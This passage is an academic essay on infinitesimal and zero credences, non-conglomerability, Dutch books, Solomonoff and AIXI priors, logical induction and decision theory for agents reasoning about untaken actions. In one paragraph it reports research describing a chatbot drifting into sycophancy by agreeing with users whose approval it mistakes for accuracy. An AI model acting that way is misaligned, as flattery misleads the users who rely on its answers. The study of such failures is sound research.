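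It can fail for infinite partitions. Suppose two independent fair lotteries each draw a natural number, and let A be the proposition that the first number is at least as large as the second. By symmetry, each number is equally likely to be the larger, and a tie also makes A true, so the agent's credence in A is at least 1/2. Of all pairs of numbers from 1 to n, the fraction that make A true is (n + 1)/(2n), so the exact hyperreal credence is 1/2 + 1/(2ω).

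Now suppose the agent learns that the first number is 7. A is true only if the second number is between 1 and 7, so the agent's credence in A drops to 7/ω. If the first number is k, the credence drops to k/ω, which is infinitesimal for every natural number k. The agent can therefore lose money as follows:

1. Before the draws, a bookmaker offers it a $1 bet on A for $0.49. The agent values the bet at slightly more than $0.50, so it buys.
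2. The agent learns the first number, k, and conditionalizes.
3. The bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $0.01. The agent now values it at k/ω dollars, so it sells.

Whatever the two numbers are, the agent has lost $0.48. The bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks, and the agent can foresee the whole sequence. If it expects to sell in step 3, it should be willing to pay up to $0.49 after step 1 to avoid learning the first number. If it had learned the second number instead, its credence in A would have risen to within an infinitesimal of 1.

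The same trade wouldn't work if the lotteries drew numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. A low first number would lower the agent's credence in A and a high one would raise it, and these effects would balance on average. In the infinite lottery, every number is low, because only finitely many numbers lie below it and infinitely many lie above.

Pruss (2024) describes a related game in which a player tries to match or beat a number drawn by an infinite fair lottery. Any particular number has a zero or infinitesimal chance of winning. But if the player picks by an independent fair lottery of the same kind, the chance of winning is at least 1/2. Picking at random therefore seems far better than naming a number, but once the player sees the number drawn, its chance of winning is again zero or infinitesimal.

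Even a single lottery over the natural numbers causes trouble. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) divide the numbers into the groups {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, each with one odd number and two even numbers. An agent's credence that the winning number is odd starts at about 1/2, but it becomes 1/3 when the agent learns which group contains the winner. With four even numbers per group instead of two, it would become 1/5. By choosing which grouping to ask about, the agent can make its credence that the winner is odd any rational number between 0 and 1.

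### What countable additivity changes

Replacing the infinitesimals with zeros doesn't prevent the loss. Suppose an agent has real-valued credences that are only finitely additive, with credence 0 in each ticket. Its credence in A is 1/2 before the draws and falls to 0, instead of k/ω, after it learns the first number. It still buys the bet for $0.49 and sells it for $0.01. De Finetti had an example of this kind in 1930, three decades before Robinson's hyperreals.

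Countably additive credences do prevent it. If B₁, B₂, … is a countable partition, then

P(A) = P(A | B₁)P(B₁) + P(A | B₂)P(B₂) + …,

where any term with P(Bᵢ) = 0 counts as 0. The weights P(B₁), P(B₂) and so on sum to 1, so P(A) is again a weighted average of the conditional credences and can't lie outside their bounds. For example, suppose each lottery draws 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. The agent's credence in A is then 2/3. It falls to 1/2 if the first number is 1, but rises to 3/4 if the number is 2 and to 7/8 if it is 3. A bookmaker can't be sure of buying the bet back cheaply.

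These lotteries aren't fair, though. In a paper on countable additivity, Easwaran reports that many philosophers follow de Finetti in objecting that the principle excludes fair lotteries over the natural numbers. They also find it arbitrary to stop at countable collections, because they think the arguments for the principle would extend to infinite collections of any size. That extension would also rule out spreading credence evenly over a dartboard.

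Easwaran's premise about favorable bets suggests a reason to stop at countable collections. An agent with zero or infinitesimal credence in each lottery ticket should be willing to sell a $1 bet on ticket 1 for $0.25, on ticket 2 for $0.125, and so on, halving the price each time. If it sells them all, it collects $0.50 and must pay out $1. But a dartboard has uncountably many points, and uncountably many positive prices add up to an infinite amount, so selling a bet on every point at a favorable price can't guarantee a loss. The premise therefore defends zero credence in each point of the dartboard but counts against a fair lottery over the natural numbers, whether each ticket gets zero or infinitesimal credence.

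The argument doesn't apply to many other uses of infinitesimals. Suppose the standard parts of an agent's credences are countably additive, as they can be for the dart and for an endless run of tosses. Over a countable partition, the standard part of its credence in A is then a weighted average of the standard parts of its conditional credences, and the members with infinitesimal credence have zero total weight. Learning which member is true therefore can't be certain to lower the agent's credence in A by more than an infinitesimal, so a bookmaker who deals in cents has no guaranteed profit. The problem would return if the agent learned that the dart had hit one of a countably infinite set of points it considers equally likely, because it would then face a fair lottery over those points.

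Uncountable partitions cause problems even for countably additive credences. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine an agent called Gretel who throws a dart at a square board. A vertical strip covering one third of the board contains as many vertical lines as there are points outside it, so we can pair the lines one-to-one with the outside points. These pairs form a partition of the board. Whichever pair Gretel learns the dart hit, she should presumably think it far more likely that the dart hit the line than the point. Her credence that it landed in the strip therefore jumps from 1/3 to nearly 1.

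Gretel avoids this if she has no conditional credences given propositions of credence 0, but then she has no rule for updating when she learns which pair the dart hit. Arntzenius and colleagues think this drawback is too serious. Kolmogorov's theory of such conditional probabilities preserves conglomerability by letting them depend on the partition that the evidence comes from, which raises other difficulties. So an agent with ordinary real-valued credences has a version of the same problem when its evidence is this precise.

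### Replies to the certain loss

De Finetti was not troubled by losses that take infinitely many bets. As *Beyond Finite Additivity* explains, he pointed out that Dutch book arguments assume that a sum of fair bets is itself fair, which is not strictly true for anyone averse to risk. He accepted this assumption as an approximation in the argument for the basic axioms, which needs at most three small bets. That is a good answer to someone who proposes to buy a bet on every ticket in the lottery. It is less convincing for the two draws, because the agent makes only two small trades, even though the bookmaker must be ready to make the second after any first number.

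Arntzenius and colleagues treat simultaneous and successive offers separately. To show that infinitely many good deals can make a bad package, they imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she wants. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Eve does better to take each piece, whatever else she takes, but taking them all is a disaster. She should therefore choose among whole sets of pieces. Likewise, an agent that must decide all at once which lottery bets to sell can sell any finite number of them. A larger finite number is always better, so no choice is best, but the agent need not sell them all.

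When the offers come one after another, the result depends on whether the agent can commit in advance to refusing later ones. Before the draws, the agent in the two-draw case values its bet on A at over $0.50, so it expects to do better by keeping the bet than by selling it for $0.01. If it can commit to keeping the bet, it should, and the bookmaker's plan fails. If it can't, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that it is rational to sell when the time comes. The agent then loses because it can't control its later choices, and they don't count that as irrational.

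Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disputes this defense. The defense relies on the assumption that leading agents to disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if this happens only when the agents can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that this assumption has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge another drawback. The agent in the two-draw case violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires an agent's present credence to equal its expectation of its future credence. The agent has credence of about 1/2 in A but is certain that its credence will soon be almost 0. It expects this change to come from ordinary conditionalization, not from memory loss or faulty reasoning.

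A commitment to keep the bet seems better than giving up conditionalization, because it changes what the agent does without distorting what it believes. If the agent instead kept its credence in A at 1/2 after learning the first number, it wouldn't sell, but its credences would make little sense. If the first number is 7, A is true only if the second number is one of seven tickets in a fair infinite lottery, and the agent would have to give those seven tickets half its credence.

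In *The qualitative paradox of non-conglomerability*, DiBella (2018) reconstructs the problem without numerical credences. The agent only compares its confidence in one proposition, given some evidence, with its confidence in another. Suppose these comparisons satisfy axioms that Bernard Koopman proposed in 1940 and treat both lotteries as fair. Given any first number, the agent is no more confident in A than it is that one particular ticket out of three equally likely ones will win. Given any second number, it is at least as confident in A as it is that one particular ticket out of two equally likely ones will win. If its comparisons were conglomerable over both partitions, its confidence in A would have to be both at most one-third and at least one-half, which is impossible, so they must fail to be conglomerable over at least one.

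DiBella compares this to a breakdown of proof by cases, the rule that whatever follows in every case follows outright. Wenmackers reports that DiBella concludes non-conglomerability is not a suitable criticism of non-Archimedean probability, because the failure is already present in the comparisons the numbers represent. That seems right as a defense of infinitesimals against zeros, but the agent still loses its $0.48. A critic could equally take the result as a reason to reject fair lotteries over the natural numbers.

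DiBella resists that conclusion in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*. He argues that a qualitative version of the countable additivity argument against fair lotteries over the natural numbers would also count against uniform distributions over a continuum, like the one for the dart. He concludes that these lotteries are no more problematic than those distributions.

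The physicist E. T. Jaynes rejected both in their bare form, because he held that an infinite set has no properties in probability theory until someone specifies the limiting process that generates it from finite sets. On this view, an agent facing the two draws must first calculate with lotteries over the numbers 1 to N. For every N, its credence in A is the average of the credences it might have after learning the first number, so the bookmaker can't guarantee a profit. The bookmaker can do so only if the agent holds the first number fixed while letting N grow without limit, and Jaynes would say that no actual lottery gives the agent a reason to do that.

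## What evidence can do to a zero or infinitesimal credence

Defenders of regularity also argue that an agent should replace a credence of 0, which evidence seems unable to raise, with an infinitesimal one so that it can still learn. But an infinitesimal credence can rise to a non-infinitesimal one only if the agent observes an event to which it gave a zero or infinitesimal chance. An agent that receives its evidence as finite strings of symbols may never observe such an event.

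### The stubbornness argument

Lewis wrote that an agent that learns by conditionalization and starts with credence 0 in some possibilities "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". A ∩ B can't be more likely than A, so if P(A) = 0, then P(A ∩ B) = 0 as well. For any evidence B with positive probability,

P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B) = 0.

Skyrms gave the same argument, and Timothy Williamson treats it as a reason to reject the Bayesian picture.

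Easwaran replies that the argument covers only evidence with positive probability. Suppose an agent has credence 0 that a dart will hit point a, then learns that it hit either a or b. The ratio formula leaves the agent's new credence in a undefined, but theories that take conditional credence as basic allow it to be 1/2, or any other number from 0 to 1. One could object that nobody learns anything so precise. Easwaran answers that if so, it isn't stubborn to refuse to believe that the dart hit a.

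This answer works better for the dart than for a scientific law. Nobody can observe all ravens at once, yet a long run of black ravens seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. An agent with credence 0 in that claim would keep that credence at 0 after seeing the run.

Easwaran's main point, however, is that infinitesimal credences face the same problem. Suppose P(A) = ε, where ε is infinitesimal, and P(B) is at least 1/n for some natural number n. Then

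P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B) ≤ ε / (1/n) = nε,

which is still infinitesimal. Evidence with a probability of one in a trillion can multiply the credence by a trillion at most. Only evidence that was itself minuscule can give the agent a high credence in A, so if Lewis's complaint counts against zero, it counts against infinitesimals too.

### Infinitesimals as fallbacks

The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their credences. When an agent conditionalizes, it multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If the odds start at an infinitesimal ε and the likelihood ratio is 10¹², they rise to 10¹²ε, which is still infinitesimal. A thousand independent results of the same strength would raise them to 10¹²⁰⁰⁰ε, which is also infinitesimal.

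The exception is evidence that every hypothesis with a real credence rules out. Suppose a machine prints letters, and an agent considers three hypotheses about it:

- h₀, with credence 1 − ε − ε², is that it prints A and B equally often.
- h₁, with credence ε, is that it prints A, B and C equally often.
- h₂, with credence ε², is that it prints A, B, C and D equally often.

As long as the machine prints only A and B, the agent's credences in h₁ and h₂ shrink. If it prints a C, that rules out h₀. If the C is the first letter printed, the remaining weights are ε × 1/3 for h₁ and ε² × 1/4 for h₂, so the odds of h₂ against h₁ are 3ε/4. The agent's credence in h₁ then jumps from ε to just short of 1. If the machine later prints a D, that rules out h₁ too, and the agent's credence in h₂ becomes 1.

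The infinitesimals thus act as an ordered list of fallbacks. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern 2018) describes an agent that works through such a list directly. The agent judges everything by its first hypothesis until it observes something with probability 0 under that hypothesis, then moves to the next hypothesis that allows the observation. Halpern proves that when there are finitely many possibilities, ordered lists of real-valued probability functions can represent the same rankings of bets with real payoffs as infinitesimal probabilities can. A programmer could therefore build fallbacks of this kind without infinitesimals.

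An agent can also switch to a fallback hypothesis when its leading hypothesis gives the evidence an infinitesimal probability rather than 0. Suppose an agent is nearly certain that a coin is fair but has an infinitesimal credence that it has two heads. The agent then somehow learns that an endless series of tosses all landed heads, which has probability 1/2^ω if the coin is fair. Its new credence in two heads depends on the size of the infinitesimal it started with. The credence jumps to nearly 1 if it started at 1/ω, rises to about 1/2 if it started at 1/2^ω, and remains infinitesimal if it started at 1/4^ω.

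### An agent with finite inputs

No agent finishes watching an endless series of tosses. Suppose a digital agent receives one bit at a time, so that after t steps its evidence is a string x of t bits. It has an infinitesimal credence ε in some hypothesis h, and its ordinary hypotheses, those with real credences, together give x a probability of at least r, where r is a positive real number. Then

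P(h | x) = ε × P(x | h) / P(x) ≤ ε / r.

Dividing an infinitesimal by a positive real number gives an infinitesimal. So if the ordinary hypotheses give every finite string a positive real probability, the agent's credence in h is infinitesimal at every finite time, even if h is true and predicted every bit with certainty.

The condition is easy to meet. Suppose the agent has a credence of one in a million that its input bits are pure noise, like tosses of a fair coin. That credence alone gives every string of t bits a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ × 2⁻ᵗ. For a gigabyte of input, this bound is extremely small but still a positive real number.

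The same bound applies to any group of hypotheses whose total credence is infinitesimal, but not to groups with a real total. An agent that spreads its credence evenly over the possible biases of a coin can learn that the bias is between 0.49 and 0.51, because that proposition starts with a credence of 0.02. Its credence in any exact bias stays infinitesimal.

Giving h credence ε instead of 0 also changes the agent's probability for the next bit by at most an infinitesimal. Any practical benefit of the infinitesimal must come from other uses, such as breaking ties or weighing infinite stakes.

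Fallbacks do matter if the designers have ruled out some inputs. Suppose all of a thermostat's ordinary hypotheses give probability 0 to readings above 60 degrees, and it reads 200. An infinitesimal credence that the sensor is broken would then rise to a non-infinitesimal one. But a credence of one in a billion would also rise, and it could grow gradually as the sensor began to drift. Its disadvantage is that it can influence decisions before any such evidence arrives, if the stakes are high enough.

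### Positive real credences for laws and programs

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, works out the raven case for an agent that treats ravens as random draws from an infinite population and spreads its credence evenly over the possible values of the fraction that is black. After 98 black ravens, the agent is more than 99% confident that at least 95% of ravens are black. Its credence that the fraction is exactly 1 is still 0, and it gives a probability of 1/100 to the next raven not being black.

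Making the population finite doesn't solve the problem. If there are a million ravens and the agent has seen 999, all black, its credence that all million are black is only about 0.1%. It would have to see most of the ravens before it believed the law.

One could settle for approximate laws, but Hutter prefers to give the exact law a positive real credence. Suppose the agent starts with credence 1/2 that the fraction of ravens that are black is exactly 1, and spreads the rest evenly over the other possible fractions. After 98 black ravens, its credence in the law is 99/100, and its probability that the next raven is not black is 1/10,000. An infinitesimal starting credence ε in the law would make almost no difference. After 98 black ravens it would have grown only to about 99ε, and the probability that the next raven is not black would still be within an infinitesimal of 1/100.

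Ray Solomonoff extended this remedy in 1964 to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each hypothesis h gets a prior weight of

2^(−K(h)),

where K(h), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A hypothesis that needs 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1024, and one that needs 100 bits gets about 8 × 10⁻³¹. There are only countably many programs, and with a suitable way of encoding them the weights sum to at most 1, so real numbers suffice. The exact fairness of a coin gets a positive weight, as does every other bias that a program can compute.

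Positive real weights also limit how often the agent can go wrong. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight w and determines every symbol. The agent's probability for the whole observed string then never falls below w, so it can give the observed symbol a low probability only a limited number of times. Hutter shows that the probabilities it gives to wrong symbols, summed over all steps, total at most ln(1/w). For a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to specify, and so has weight 2^-100, this is about 69. If w were infinitesimal, ln(1/w) would be infinite, so the bound would put no finite limit on the total.

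Solomonoff's prior gives weight 0 to hypotheses that no program can specify, even approximately. An agent that uses this prior but considers those hypotheses possible violates regularity. But the noise hypothesis has a short program, so the bound for digital agents applies. Giving these hypotheses infinitesimal weights would therefore not improve the agent's learning at any finite time. The agent can often do well without these hypotheses. If a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, a short program can start from a uniform prior over all biases and converge on the right value.

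The larger difficulty is that no program can compute K. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that computable approximations lose the guarantee of learning every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence it never learns by always choosing the next bit to be the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the predictor. The predictor gives the first n bits a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so its real-valued credence in the whole infinite sequence is 0. Making that credence infinitesimal wouldn't help, because the predictor would still give each correct bit a probability of at most 1/2.

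### Recovering from zero in logical induction

An agent may also be uncertain about mathematics, because it hasn't had time to work out what follows from its axioms. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. It treats each probability as the market price of a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices must be good enough that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

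The algorithm, a logical inductor, doesn't learn by conditionalization, so a price of 0 need not be permanent. Even if it set every price to 0 on day 23, its sequence of prices would still qualify as a logical inductor. But by the non-dogmatism theorem, if the axioms don't refute a sentence, its price doesn't converge to 0.

The proof uses a trader who starts with $1. When the price of a bet on the sentence falls below 50 cents, the trader spends 50 cents and gets at least one bet. When it falls below 25 cents, the trader spends 25 cents on at least one more, and so on. If the price kept falling toward 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of bets while spending no more than $1. Because the axioms never rule out that the sentence is true, the trader's possible winnings would have no limit, which the market is supposed to prevent.

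The same trader would do just as well if the price settled at an infinitesimal, because the price would still fall below every power of 1/2. Non-dogmatism therefore requires more than regularity does, because the limiting probability must be a positive real number. *Logical Induction* also gives a lower bound on this probability, a fixed constant times 2^(−κ), where κ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence.

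Theories with infinitely many axioms need a separate theorem. If an agent gave each axiom of set theory an independent probability of 1/2, its probability for the first n axioms together would be 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0. If the axioms are consistent, a logical inductor's limiting probability for the first n axioms stays above some fixed positive real number for every n. Solomonoff's prior has no such positive lower bound for the completions of arithmetic or set theory.

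### Bad universal priors

Giving every computable hypothesis a positive real credence still doesn't ensure that an agent acts well. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a general agent, gives positive prior weight to every computable environment and chooses actions to maximize its expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some priors of this kind make AIXI behave terribly.

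Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy, however poor. It gives about 99% of the agent's credence to an environment that works normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. It shares the rest among all computable environments in the usual way. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift credence between them. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a deviation has an expected value of less than 0.01, so the agent follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

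For example, suppose the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI sticks to the policy and does worse than random guessing. It may still predict its own rewards accurately the whole time, because it learns about the part of the environment it sees. With an infinitesimal credence in the normal environments, it would be even more dogmatic and would follow the policy as long as it expected any positive real reward.

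Leike and Hutter trace the failure to a lack of exploration. Agents can explore more, but BayesExp, one algorithm guaranteed to do well eventually, has to take actions that by its own credences are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as another remedy. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credences, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. It would pick a hypothesis with infinitesimal credence only with infinitesimal probability, so replacing zero credences with infinitesimal ones would add almost no exploration.

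### When the truth is missing from the list

Much recent work concerns agents that have no hypothesis matching the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 25% or 60% of the time. As the tosses accumulate, the agent will become almost certain of 60%, because it fits the data better than 25%. If the agent's prior also gives the fair coin a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and half the tosses land heads, its credence in the fair coin will exceed its credence in 60% within about 11,300 tosses. If its prior credence in the fair coin is infinitesimal instead, the agent will stay almost certain of 60% forever.

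When an agent's actions affect what it observes, the error can sustain itself. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose beliefs settle on whichever available model best fits the data their own behavior produces. In its account of sycophancy, a chatbot can't distinguish a user's approval from its own accuracy, so agreeing with users produces feedback that seems to justify more agreement. By the same reasoning as for the coin, an infinitesimal credence in the correct model would not break the cycle if the wrong models gave all the feedback a positive real probability.

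An agent is especially likely to lack the true hypothesis if its environment contains other agents like itself. To predict another agent, it needs a hypothesis that describes the other's strategy, which may depend on the other's predictions about the first agent's strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad class of strategies that contains an agent's best responses when it is uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. Each agent could then give the others' actual strategies a positive probability.

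Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct such a class, which includes every computable strategy. They use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely but can't determine how close the current approximation is. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, acknowledge progress with reflective oracles but still regard finding a general and natural class as an open problem.

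Kosoy and Pathak instead let each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. A hypothesis might limit the average outcome of each action and leave everything else to an adversary. The agent tries to do as well as if it had known the true limits from the start and chosen the action with the best guaranteed reward. For one family of such problems, they give an efficient algorithm. Its total expected shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Several small generalizations make the problem NP-hard.

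*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a related approach in which an agent maximizes its worst-case expected reward. The agents choose repeatedly between two options, one of which gives a reward more often. In risky worlds, that option can also lose 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a standard Bayesian agent that started with a 1% credence that its world was risky had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the worst-case agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior of 99% matched the worst-case agent exactly.

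The agent with the bad prior had a positive real credence in the truth, but learning it could require a disaster. The worst-case agent also lost reward by being cautious where it didn't need to be. When only 1% of worlds were risky, its median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that had the correct prior and always chose the option with the highest expected reward.

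## Reasoning about actions the agent is certain not to take

An agent may never observe an event to which it gave credence 0, but it may have to reason about one every time it makes a choice. To find its best action, it must work out what to expect from each action it could take. If it is certain that it will take the best one, it has credence 0 in taking any other, and the ratio formula leaves its credences conditional on those other actions undefined, so it can't use them to evaluate those actions. This problem can arise with only two actions, so it doesn't depend on there being infinitely many possibilities.

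### An agent that knows it will choose well

In evidential decision theory, an agent ranks its actions by the utility it expects given that it takes each one. In *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, Pruss (2026) imagines such an agent that will receive $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if tails. Before the toss, the agent can leave the coin fair or load it so that tails has probability 3/4. Leaving it fair is worth 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 1 = $3, and loading it is worth 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = $2, so a perfectly rational agent leaves it fair.

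If the agent knows that it is perfectly rational, however, its credence that it will load the coin is 0, and its expected utility given that it does so is undefined, so it cannot compare the two actions. But then nothing guarantees that it will leave the coin fair, so its credence in loading the coin can be positive again. The agent can then compare the actions, and the reasoning starts over.

One reply is that real agents always have some chance of slipping up. In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) is not fully satisfied with this, because even an imperfect person choosing between a donut and a year of torture may have no chance of choosing the torture. The reply also makes it hard to apply I. J. Good's theorem about free information. Under certain independence conditions, a perfectly rational choice made with more information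 has at least as high an expected value as one made with less. For example, if one of two boxes contains $10 and an agent has credence 1/2 in each, choosing blindly is worth $5 and choosing after a free look is worth $10.

The same isn't true of imperfect agents, since an agent might be so flustered by looking that it picks the empty box. To read the theorem as a truth about rationality, we need to make sense of an agent that is certain to maximize expected utility, but such an agent's expected utilities are undefined. Pruss thinks the theorem can probably be extended to the limit as agents approach perfection, but he would rather not have to do this.

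### Five dollars or ten

A computer program can come closer than a person to Pruss's perfectly rational agent, because it can be deterministic and have access to its own source code. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if an agent's description of the world is accurate enough, every action the agent won't take has probability 0.

Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes how a program that knows its own code can go wrong when choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the program is certain that it will take the $5, its expected utility given that it takes the $10 is undefined, and it may assign this an arbitrary value. If that value is 0, the program takes the $5, and its prediction about itself is correct. It would be equally consistent for the program to be certain of taking the $10 and to expect something terrible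 from taking the $5. A program that is certain of taking the $5 would not learn from experience that this is the worse choice, because it never takes the $10.

Causal decision theory, the main rival of evidential decision theory, seems to avoid the problem. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the probability of an outcome e for an action a in the two theories as

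evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s | a),

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s),

where each sum runs over the hidden states s of the world, and do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the action to a. The evidential formula treats the action as evidence about the hidden state, but the causal one doesn't. In one of their examples, a parasite has unpleasant side effects and makes its hosts fond of cats. An evidential agent refuses to pet a kitten because petting it would be evidence of having the parasite. A causal agent pets the kitten because petting it doesn't cause the parasite.

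The causal formula does not divide by the probability of the action, and a causal model can supply P(e | s, a) directly. As Taylor notes, a causal agent therefore takes the $10. But if the agent lives in a deterministic world, the scenario in which it takes the $5 breaks a physical law, which could have other important consequences.

Pruss makes a related objection. Suppose the agent facing the coin also gets a one-cent bonus if it is perfectly rational by nature. Since its nature guarantees the bonus, leaving the coin fair seems to be worth $3.01 and loading it $2.01. But an agent that loaded the coin wouldn't be perfectly rational, so loading it also seems to be worth only $2.00. A cent makes no difference to the choice, but a $10 bonus for *not* being perfectly rational might, since loading the coin would then seem to be worth $12, against $3 for leaving it fair. The do-notation lets the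 agent calculate with an action it can't take, but it doesn't specify which other facts to hold fixed.

### Keeping every action possible

The simplest remedy is never to give an action credence 0. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model of the world to be action-positive, meaning that it gives every available action a positive probability after any history it allows. They admit that this makes the model inaccurate, because the agent's policy is deterministic. But the agent is part of its environment, which might alter its program, so it may not take the actions it planned. For a physical machine, this seems a good reason to give every action a small real-valued credence, whether or not its designers want it to explore.

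The requirement covers single actions but not endless plans. Everitt and colleagues extend evidential decision theory to a series of choices in two ways, with the agent conditioning either on its next action alone or on its whole policy. Their agent has a finite lifetime. If it lived forever and gave each of two actions a probability of 1/2 at every step, any particular endless series of actions would be as unlikely as an endless run of heads. Conditioning on that series would again mean conditioning on something of zero or infinitesimal probability.

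Agents with very broad priors satisfy the requirement automatically. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper requires their predictions to contain a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every finite history has a positive probability. A single hypothesis of pure noise again ensures this. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that uses a universal prior over its own actions and observations together. All its conditional probabilities exist, but they can be badly wrong. In one environment, each reward equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability the agent's model assigns to the correct rewards approaches 0. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such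 a sequence. They also show that rescaling the prior so that its probabilities sum to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic computable environment.

A designer can also make the agent explore by having it occasionally take a random action. Suppose the program in the 5-and-10 problem knows that 1% of the time it takes the bill it thinks is worse. Its expected utility given that it takes the $10 is then exactly 10, so it can't keep believing that the $5 is better. But it still takes the $5 in one choice out of a hundred, which loses it an average of 5 cents per choice.

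Exploration can also do much greater harm. In the Scary Door problem, doors of a certain shade of red may hide monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed, and the agent can't find out without opening one. If the agent has a 0.001 probability of opening each red door it passes, it has a 63% chance of opening at least one of the first thousand. If the designers exempt red doors from exploration, opening one has probability 0 again, and the agent may never learn whether the doors are safe.

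When an agent faces the same choice many times, exploring unfamiliar actions gives it information it can use later. In a single choice between $5 and $10, it has nothing to learn, so exploration serves only to ensure that the agent's credences conditional on each action are defined. Critics call this use of exploration a hack. It also fails if the agent can tell in advance whether it will explore, because whenever it learns that it won't, the actions it would take only by exploring have probability 0.

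An infinitesimal chance of exploring would define the conditional credences and, as long as the stakes are finite, reduce expected utility only infinitesimally. But no program can take an action with infinitesimal probability by tossing finitely many coins. The infinitesimal could only be part of the agent's beliefs about itself, and it would need some other justification.

### Agents that explore less and less

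Taylor's justification is that the bad belief is unstable. Suppose the program gives a probability of 1/n to taking the $10, for some large n. Its expected utility given that it takes the $10 is then 10, so it prefers the $10. As n grows, the probability approaches 0, but the conditional expected utility stays at 10, so its limit is 10. Taylor uses limits of this kind to define the missing conditionals. She calls the resulting theory conditional oracle evidential decision theory (COEDT), after the oracle that the agent consults.

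The oracle is a hypothetical device that tells the agent which of two actions has the higher expected utility, even though the answer may depend on what the agent does after hearing it. An ordinary version could give any answer when one of the actions has probability 0, which is how the agent could get stuck with the $5. Taylor first considers random oracles that give every possible combination of answers with positive probability. An agent that consulted one of these would take each bill with positive probability, so the question of which is better would have a correct answer, the $10. She then requires the real oracle's answers to be limits of correct answers about random oracles that approach the real one.

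Since the correct answer is the same at every stage, the agent takes the $10 with probability 1. Taylor also uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle meeting her conditions exists for any finite collection of programs that always halt. The agent itself never explores, so it can reliably take the $10 while refusing to open red doors, but it still can't learn whether the doors are safe.

### Trembling hands in games

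Taylor compares her theory to trembling-hand equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975 to deal with moves that rational players never make. Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, argues that infinitesimals are the right way to represent the trembles. His simplest example has two players who always receive the same payoff:

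1. Player I can stop, in which case each player gets 1, or pass the move to player II.
2. If player II gets the move, it can choose *a*, which gives each player 2, or *d*, which gives each player 0.

The players should obviously reach the payoff of 2. But "I stops, and II would choose *d*" is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If player II would choose *d*, player I gets 1 by stopping and 0 by passing. If player I stops, player II never moves, so it gets 1 whatever it plans to do.

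Now suppose that player I intends to stop but passes by mistake with infinitesimal probability ε. Player II's expected payoff is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 2 = 1 + ε if it plans *a*,

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 0 = 1 − ε if it plans *d*.

Player II therefore plans *a*. Player I can foresee this and passes on purpose, because passing now gives an expected payoff of 2. If player II also has an infinitesimal chance of choosing *d* by mistake, that payoff changes only by an infinitesimal. The trembles eliminate the bad equilibrium even though they change each expected payoff by less than any positive real amount.

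Hammond also considers a version with one player, in which chance gives the agent the choice between *a* and *d* with probability 0. The agent could leave this choice undecided unless it arises. This doesn't work with two players, because player I has to know what player II would do before deciding whether to stop. An agent that needs to predict others' reactions therefore has more use for conditional credences given zero-probability events than one that only plans its own.

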